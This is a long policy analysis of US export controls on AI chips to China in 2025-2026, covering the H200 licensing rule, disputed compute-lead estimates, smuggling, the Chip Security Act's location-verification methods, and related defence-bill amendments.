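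The rule that moved the H200 to case-by-case review took effect the next day. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the performance limits are a processing score of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 fits comfortably below both. An applicant also has to meet several conditions:

- Customers in the United States must not wait longer for their chips because of the exports, and factories must not divert capacity from them.
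- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that forbidden users do not get access remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country.

Chinese companies that want the chips for data centres outside China still face a presumption of denial. The conditions protect American supply and are meant to keep the chips from forbidden users. None of them concerns the safety of the models that buyers would train, so they do little to address safety advocates' worries about loss of control.

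### Approved chips that did not arrive

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, all Nvidia H200s or AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) that the department had approved 21 of the 54 applications, denied one, returned nine without a decision and was still reviewing 23. Five of the returned applications were for more than 1.1 million chips bound for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

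Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly linked to the Chinese military. Being listed does not by itself prohibit exports. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received more than 30% of the total and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

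Lau and colleagues report that none of these chips had shipped by 11 May. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by that date, but that Beijing had not yet approved any purchases and was considering whether to make companies buy a fixed ratio of domestic chips with every H200. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing unnamed sources, that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

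On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A single H200 reportedly cost $40,000 to $55,000 in 2025, so those sales would equal roughly 45,000 to 60,000 chips, at most a tenth of the reported stockpile. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the reported price or stockpile size is wrong.

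Politicians have already blurred the difference between approval and delivery. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That is close to the number in Mast's records, but those count approvals and cover AMD as well as Nvidia.

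### How much sales would change the American lead

Opponents of the sales often quote an estimate that chip exports could cut America's compute advantage over China from 30-fold to 1.7-fold. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the safety camp, warns against this in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The numbers come from the Institute for Progress's October 2025 Blackwell report. They concern the B30A, a chip Washington never approved for sale to China, and measure the computing power each country would add in 2026, not the total it owns. The institute put the existing American lead in AI supercomputers at about fivefold.

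The institute expected American companies to make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumed that customers in the United States get three quarters of the American chips that do not go to China, and customers in allied countries get the rest. Without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would therefore get 0.75 × 6.89 million, or 5.17 million, which is 31 times China's 167,000.

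To get the 1.7 figure, the institute assumed that China buys 45% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia makes about 63% of American AI chips, so China would get 28% of the total, or 1.95 million. Its own production would raise that to 2.12 million. If the factories cannot make more chips, the United States would receive three quarters of the remaining 4.94 million, or 3.70 million, which is 1.7 times China's supply. If the factories can expand to meet Chinese demand, American customers would still get 5.17 million, or 2.4 times China's supply.

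| Assumption about China's access | US lead if supply can grow | US lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31x | 31x |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of American chips | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| All American AI chip companies sell on that scale | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

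The 26% was Nvidia's share of revenue from China before the 2022 controls. The 45% is based on an analogy with chipmaking equipment, which Chinese companies stockpiled so heavily in 2024 that several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. Changing the smuggling assumption produces the largest drop of any single change in the table. Since the institute believed that smuggling was already happening at about the assumed rate, the realistic comparison starts from 11 or 12, and quoting "31 to 1.7" exaggerates the effect of the sales.

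The institute repeated the analysis for the H200 in December. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend the same amount but get only 70% as much computing power. It gave its results as ranges because Blackwell chips can work with 4-bit numbers, Hopper chips can't, and nobody knew how much AI companies would use them. With no exports or smuggling, the lead was 21 to 49 times. With unlimited H200 sales, it fell to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, although the body of the report gives the lower figure as 1.3.

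The January rule capped sales, however. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question was whether China got a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The 880,000 approved by May fall between those amounts. On the October report's measure, they equal about 232,000 B300s, more than all Chinese chipmakers were expected to produce in 2026. If every one had arrived, the lead would have fallen from 31 to about 13, or from about 12 to about 8 with smuggling at the assumed rate. A hawk would consider that a large loss, but it is much smaller than the one Alexander warned about.

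The institute's weakest assumption turned out to be about Chinese demand. It thought Beijing's restrictions would be short-lived or limited because Huawei could not supply enough chips. But Beijing was willing to leave Chinese companies short of chips, even though they wanted the H200. By late October 2026, an unofficial seller was asking three times the previous year's price for a server.

### The case for selling and the replies

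Huang's main argument is that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he told investors in 2025, and he has blamed export controls for Huawei's rise. In October 2025 he complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to nothing, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He also wants American chips and software to become a world standard, as the dollar is, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's products, they depend on an American company. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, but that doesn't make it wrong.

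White House officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell and later chips would slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement, Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Alexander quotes a New York Times report that David Sacks had questioned Washington's consensus that selling AI chips abroad was bad for the country. The administration also argued that the chips for sale were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

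Older chips can still be very useful in large numbers. In December 2025, Hopper chips powered 18 of the world's 20 largest publicly documented AI clusters. Nvidia advertised its Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at inference, but the Institute for Progress calculated that most of this advantage disappears in a fair comparison. It divided the figure by 2 for 4-bit arithmetic, which companies were not yet using at scale, by 3.5 for a networking advantage that applies only to some tasks, and by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper, which left Blackwell 1.7 times better for the money. For some large models, the institute still put the advantage at up to 5 times. It estimated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more on H200s. The White House's argument gets stronger as Nvidia releases new generations, though, and Beijing's delays lasted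 through much of the period when the H200 was most valuable.

In reply to the Huawei argument, the institute estimated that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, because export controls deny China the best chipmaking machines. If Huawei sells everything it can make, an imported H200 adds to China's total computing power without taking sales from Huawei. This doesn't answer another version of the argument, that a complete ban might push China's best AI companies to use Huawei's unreliable software and help repair it. The institute accepted that this was plausible, but replied that Beijing was already making DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, work with Huawei, and that better software would be of little use without more chips.

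Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied more simply that Beijing would not let itself become dependent. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", he wrote in January 2026, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He expected China to build its own chip industry anyway, and thought sales would only help it in the meantime. Alexander agrees and says that China has repeatedly bought foreign technology and then made its own. He also asks people who say scarcity makes Chinese researchers more efficient why they don't want safety rules a hundred times stricter, to make American researchers more efficient too.

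Beijing's behaviour since then largely supports Amodei. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give Chinese processors priority for inference. Huawei's chips were hardest to substitute for Nvidia's in training. Inference would have given Nvidia a large, steady market in which Chinese dependence might grow, and Beijing tried to keep that market for its own companies. China thus got some of the benefit of the sales while avoiding much of the dependence that was supposed to justify them.

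### How the opponents argued

The hawks talked mostly about war and theft. Mast called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and described Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, as quoted in w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*. In April 2026, he and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, praised the controls for strengthening America's position in the "AI Arms Race", according to the committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026). At a hearing on the H200 rule, lawmakers and witnesses played down the possibility that China was about to overtake the United States but still warned that the chips could speed up its military and AI programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

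People from the safety camp used much of the same language. In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, the safety-minded blogger Zvi quotes Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who said the sale would "unilaterally surrender our greatest AI advantage to the Chinese Communist Party" and ended with "America First!". Alexander repeats the comparison with selling Russia nuclear weapons in the Cold War. He says safety advocates want to win the race because they feel "a natural reluctance" to let superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) "fall into the hands of dictators". His argument is about who controls the technology and assumes that someone can control it. The Institute for Progress, whose figures both bloggers use, based its case on American competitiveness and warned that the B30A would spread through China's national security establishment. The risk of losing control of AI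 plays almost no part in these arguments.

One reason, which Alexander states openly, is that his essay answers people who accuse safety advocates of losing the race with China. A note explains that he accepts the race framework for the purposes of the post. He estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold American lead to about 9.8-fold. Chip sales could reduce the lead far more, yet Sacks and others who attacked safety laws in the name of the race supported the sales. Opposing the sales therefore gave safety advocates a way to show that they were not weak on China. Alexander also cites, to the movement's credit, the Washington Examiner's claim that effective altruists were behind some of the strongest bills protecting America's lead.

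Warren brought the two causes together differently, by supporting both but treating them as separate questions. In December 2025 she accused Trump of "selling out our national security", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. At the hearing a year later, she called for limits on the "unlimited development" of AI, then said that whatever people thought of regulation, no American she had met wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. A senator who wants to restrain American AI companies can join a Republican who doesn't in making a case against Nvidia, without the two agreeing on what those companies should be allowed to build.

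### Whether withholding chips makes AI safer

Some AI safety advocates doubt that the chip controls should stay tight. One reason is that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it is dangerous whether a Chinese or an American company builds it. American companies are ahead, so slowing China does little to delay the first such system.

The institute's own model strengthens this objection. When supply is fixed, every chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to another customer, who is in the United States three-quarters of the time. Total computing power stays the same, but the companies closest to superintelligence hold more of it. A ban reduces the total only when supply can grow. Nvidia's position in late 2026 looked closer to fixed supply. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that when Washington barred advanced chips from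 foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, Kress said the rules would not reduce Nvidia's revenue because it had a backlog of demand. The H200 is an older product, but it competes with Blackwell for memory and factory capacity.

Safety advocates who oppose the sales can answer that a larger lead gives the United States time. Alexander estimates that ten times as much compute is worth one or two years. American companies could use part of that time to test their systems and learn how to control them without China overtaking them. If fewer countries could train the most powerful models, a treaty might also be easier to negotiate and verify. But the extra time improves safety only if the companies slow down, and the H200 rule did not require them to. If they use the additional chips to go faster, safety advocates who helped stop the sales may have brought dangerous systems closer.

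## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

Refusing to sell chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can get them through Malaysia. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills now attached to the defence bill, would require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. China hawks want the checks to stop smuggling. Some safety advocates want them also because governments could use similar checks to verify an international agreement on AI.

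### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers that contain them, before anyone exports them or transfers them abroad. Companies could use software, hardware or a physical measure, as long as it is feasible when the bill becomes law.

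Within the same 180 days, Commerce would also have to require companies with export licences to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security promptly if they have credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it. The department could also check locations itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

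Cotton's text doesn't mention kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But it orders Commerce to study stronger measures within a year, in coordination with the Defense Department. These include "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, and ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Commerce would then have two years to require any measure it found appropriate. A way of modifying a smuggled chip could well be a kill switch, so Nvidia's foreign customers had some reason to worry. The companion bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), sets the same duties and deadlines and doesn't mention kill switches either.

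A rewrite two months later was meant to reassure them. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) adds that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics, overstates this clause when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The clause means only that the bill doesn't order Commerce to require them, and a later version adds that the bill doesn't affect the department's other enforcement powers.

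The later version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is considerably looser than the original. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered it for the defence bill in June 2026.

| Subject | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year |
| What a check must show | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", such as a country under a US arms embargo |
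| Accepted methods | Any feasible way of verifying location | On-site audits, company attestations, timed signals or other methods that Commerce approves |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Kill switches | No mention, but a study of ways to modify smuggled chips | No order to require them, and no mention of that study |
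| Exemptions | None | Commerce may waive any requirement on grounds that include an undue burden on US competitiveness, after telling Congress |

The final defence bill was not yet public on 4 December, so some of these terms may have changed, although Eastland's sources called the changes to all three bills minimal.

Some safety advocates think the bill has become too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares Cotton's text with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment. The other complaint is that the bill allows "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice.

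### Who supports it

Cotton's Senate bill has eight co-sponsors, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. They are the Republicans Jim Banks, Josh Hawley, Cynthia Lummis, David McCormick and Pete Ricketts, and the Democrats Chris Coons, Maggie Hassan and Brian Schatz. Huizenga introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

The original House co-sponsors include people from both camps, according to a list from FDD Action (2026), the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. John Moolenaar is a leading China hawk. Ted Lieu later sponsored the bill on shutting down AI models, and Raja Krishnamoorthi warned about AI escaping human control a month after co-sponsoring this bill. The others are Rick Crawford, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer.

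FDD Action endorsed the bill because the United States is in "a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes much the same case. It warns that American technology will otherwise "power threats against American interests" and doesn't mention loss of control. Its argument rests almost entirely on national security, but it was written to persuade legislators, so it is weak evidence of what the group believes.

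Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) supports location checks because they would allow the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology around the world. The foundation received money from Open Philanthropy for several years. Cotton's text also says that checks could allow larger shipments to more countries, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same promise about trusted partners. This should make safety advocates uneasy if their case for export controls is that fewer organisations should be able to train dangerous models, because a measure that lets the United States export more chips could work against that goal. Supporters can answer that tracked chips in Malaysia are safer than untracked ones in China, but that depends on who uses them.

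### How much smuggling there is

Smuggled chips usually reach China through a country where they are legal. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips, or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security has too few people to trace these shipments through many countries.

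Campaigners for the bill often say that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. That figure is the middle estimate from a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security by Grunewald and Tim Fist, who put the range at 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The documented cases mostly involve much less money. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips on Southeast Asian routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a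 Singapore company that US authorities are investigating. Those purchases don't prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies diverting any chips.

The best support for the larger estimate is a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At the $36,000 to $50,000 per chip that the estimate implies, that is 20,000 to 28,000 chips, or roughly 80,000 to 110,000 a year at that rate. That quarter may not be typical, but the estimate of 140,000 is at least plausible.

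Nvidia long denied that there was a problem. Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026 the company was instead arguing that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review.

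### How a timed signal shows where a chip is

The method that supporters discuss most uses the speed of light. GPS would not work, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. In delay-based verification, a computer at a known place measures how quickly a chip answers:

1. A trusted "landmark server" sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
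3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so this time sets a maximum distance.
4. Other servers repeat the test from different places. The chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

Suppose a company has a licence to send a chip to Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's signed reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km a millisecond. The signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be within 750 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take about 26 milliseconds in fibre, and more than 17 in a vacuum, so this chip can't be in Shenzhen.

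A smuggler can make a chip seem further from the server than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because that would require a signal faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route could also cause it. The checks work only if someone investigates when a chip fails to reply quickly, and the 2026 amendment merely lets Commerce require companies to report such failures.

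The landmark server also has to be close enough to the chip. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the median accuracy of such methods at about 60 miles and expects them to identify the right country almost every time. But half the measurements are less accurate than the median, and some countries border China. Hanoi is within about 150 km of the Chinese border, so timing from Hanoi alone could rule out China only if the reply came within about a millisecond. Ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay.

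Someone could also defeat the scheme without beating the speed of light. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in another machine near the landmark server, and that machine would answer in the chip's place. Someone might take over the server, disconnect a chip, or move it between checks. The foundation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but says the hardware would need much more research. It expects software checks to deter large smuggling operations in particular, because they would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

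Checking a chip's location cannot show who is using it. For example, a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose chips are where the licence requires them to be.

### What it would cost

A small team of generalist software engineers has already built a working version for Nvidia's H100, in a few weeks and using only publicly available software. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. If so, the scheme needs new software but no new chips.

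The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates, according to Transformer, that the software update might cost less than $1 million and could take as little as six months. Checking locations worldwide would also require 100 to 500 landmark servers near major data centres, at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That might be more than necessary, since the H100 team rented servers from Google. The estimates don't include the cost of investigating chips that fail a check, which may be the larger expense for the understaffed Bureau of Industry and Security.

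The institute supplied these estimates, and one of its researchers co-wrote the study behind the smuggling number, so the case for the bill depends heavily on a small group of people. But others have reached similar conclusions. According to Infobae, CSET found in September 2026 that timed signals were the cheapest of the methods the bill allows. Infobae also reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course comply. He admitted that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

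### Objections

Nvidia told its customers that its chips should have no back doors, kill switches or spyware. It had a commercial reason to say so publicly, because China's cybersecurity regulator had asked it whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Supporters reply that a timed signal needs none of these things, since the chip only has to answer a message and keeps working even if someone moves it to Beijing. This is a good defense of timed signals but a weaker defense of the bill, because Cotton's original text called for research on modifying smuggled chips.

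The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's account of privacy has a similar gap. The group says the bill doesn't permit government surveillance, because companies would keep the location data and tell the authorities only about problems. But the bill has always allowed Commerce to keep its own record of every exported chip's location and current user, and the June 2026 amendment keeps that power. Such a record would be much less intrusive than reading a customer's data, but a foreign government might still dislike an American register of its data centres.

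Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could make the chips less secure and endanger the systems that run on them. Supporters reply that modern AI chips already prove their identity and software settings to remote computers, and that location checks would extend this feature. But any additional software that answers outside messages gives attackers another target. Cotton's bill would have Commerce examine whether stronger measures could introduce new vulnerabilities. The July 2025 draft also says the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026 the phrase had become "meaningfully undermine", which allows some added risk.

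The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. In an earlier letter, the association and other trade groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. They wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale, and pointed out that many secure data centres have no outside connection. The bill's critics had also called 180 days unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years.

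The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can prove a system works worldwide if the industry refuses to deploy it. The later texts meet the other two complaints by allowing audits for disconnected data centres and giving Commerce a year. They also say the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware.

The commercial worry is that foreign customers will avoid chips they suspect of reporting to Washington and buy from Huawei instead. For now, Huawei makes too few AI chips to supply most of them. Supporters also argue that without the checks, Washington would have to restrict sales to whole regions, which would annoy customers more. This argument is convincing only if an administration would impose such restrictions. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argues that location checks are useful only while the US government wants to limit China's access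 to chips. Approving H200 sales weakened the case for tracking that chip, but not for tracking Blackwell chips.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia was developing its own location check while the industry was still questioning whether such checks were feasible. TRT World describes an optional update that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communications with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the service, called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a tool for data centre managers. It says software on the customer's machines sends information to a cloud service, which checks cryptographically that the chips are genuine. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

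Nvidia later required Southeast Asian cloud providers to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, during the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed, it went further. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

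Nvidia's requirement makes it hard to argue that the technology is unworkable, but it is a poor substitute for a law. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and Nvidia is adding more, but only some overseas cloud providers have to use it. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers would face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can also change the terms at any time, and it earns money from the customers it is supposed to police.

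### Checking an international agreement

Rehman's post also gives the second reason some safety advocates care about this bill. Rehman wants the record of exported chips to be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty on AI.

Governments that agreed to limit the training of dangerous models would each worry that the others were cheating. They could begin by declaring their large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would compare those declarations with manufacturers' records. Location checks could then show that the declared chips were still in place. If 20,000 chips stopped responding to the checks, inspectors would know they might be in a secret data centre.

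The Chip Security Act would supply only part of this. It covers exported American chips, but not Huawei's chips or American chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. The records would belong to the Commerce Department, and the Chinese government would have no reason to trust them unless it could check them itself. A chip's location also doesn't show whether the chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A treaty would need workload verification for that. Cotton's bill included a study of workload verification, but the June 2026 amendment no longer mentions it.

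The bill's leading hawks support it for quite different reasons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Brian Mast as saying that it "is about winning the AI Arms Race". Moolenaar said that America must "defend our advantage over China", according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A hawk can comfortably support a register through which Washington learns about chips in other countries without disclosing anything about chips in America. A treaty would require disclosure in both directions, and would probably limit American companies as well as Chinese ones. Someone who wants the United States to win an arms race would probably refuse those terms.

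Foster's next proposal may test how far the two camps agree on controlling chips. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. Hawks could use such a system to make smuggled chips useless, which the current bill can't do. Safety advocates might want it to cover chips anywhere, including an American company's if it was training a dangerous AI system.

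## Export controls in the defence bills of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that restricted chip sales to China, but negotiators removed the restriction two months later. In 2026 negotiators kept three such measures in that year's bill. Safety advocates and China hawks campaigned on the same side in both years, so something other than their alliance must explain the different results.

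### The GAIN AI Act

On 2 September 2025 Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill (Congressional Record, *SA 3714*, 2025). The Act would have given American customers a right of first refusal on advanced AI chips. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), a company would have had to fill all its outstanding American orders before selling these chips to China, and could not have offered the foreign buyer a better price. The rule would have applied to countries under a full US arms embargo and to any country that hosts one of their military or intelligence bases.

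A week later Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank on economic policy, asked the Senate's leaders to keep the Act in the bill. They argued in their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) that sales to China make American buyers wait longer, because chips for both countries need the same memory, packaging and production lines. In late 2024 the wait for Nvidia's Blackwell chips was about 12 months, and smaller American buyers were at the back of the queue. Carson and Cass called the Act an "America First" measure. They didn't mention loss of control or any other danger from AI itself, although Carson's group also lobbies on those dangers.

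Nvidia had denied any meaningful shortage. Carson and Cass answered that Huang had told investors the opposite a few weeks earlier ("Everything's sold out"). They added that if Nvidia could meet American demand, the Act would not stop it from selling to China. This is a good answer to Nvidia, but it also shows a weakness in the Act, which would have come close to banning sales to China during a shortage but restricted very little otherwise. Any chips the Act kept from China would have gone to American customers, which suits hawks better than safety advocates.

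The Senate passed the Act in a package of amendments that its managers considered uncontroversial. No senator had to vote on it separately, so its passage is weak evidence of how many would have defended it against the president. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the Act, with White House backing. Huang told reporters at the Capitol that the Act was "detrimental" to the United States. A year later, at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said the best chips should go to American companies first. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill with that purpose. Huang didn't recall his earlier comment and said he didn't know the details of the Act.

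Part of the Act soon reappeared in a regulation. In a press release reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks claims that the January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the Act's core principles. The rule does protect American customers from delays, but Banks had intended that protection to impede sales, whereas the administration made it one of the conditions for allowing them.

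Chinese companies may have influenced those conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports on closed-door testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of the testimony, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and Teter passed these on in a call with US agencies. It isn't clear whether the department changed anything as a result, and the committee's chairman opposes the sales. But the episode helps explain why the hawks wanted to put the next set of limits into law.

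### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump allowed H200 sales. His six co-sponsors were all Republicans. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a sale of AI chips to China would work much like a sale of weapons:

1. The seller needs a licence for each sale of chips above certain limits. Because the limits include memory speed, they cover the H20 as well as stronger chips.
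2. At least 30 days before approving a licence, the Commerce Department sends two committees of Congress the application, with the buyer's name and the number of chips.
3. The department certifies that the buyer doesn't help China's military or intelligence services, that American customers will not go short, and that the sale will not hurt the American lead in total installed processing power.
4. Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution within those 30 days.

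The condition about processing power would be very strict if officials took it literally, since every chip sold to China narrows the American lead a little. Another clause addresses David Sacks's argument for selling, which Lawfare summarises as the view that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. The bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to determine whether access to American chips would lead China to cut back its own chipmaking.

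Congress would find it hard to block a sale, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress then needs two thirds of both chambers to override him. FDD Action (2026) points out that Congress has reviewed arms sales in the same way since 1976. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and Congress could not override him. Laura Loomer, an activist who supports Trump, was therefore wrong to claim, as quoted in Newsmax, that the bill "hands veto power to Congress".

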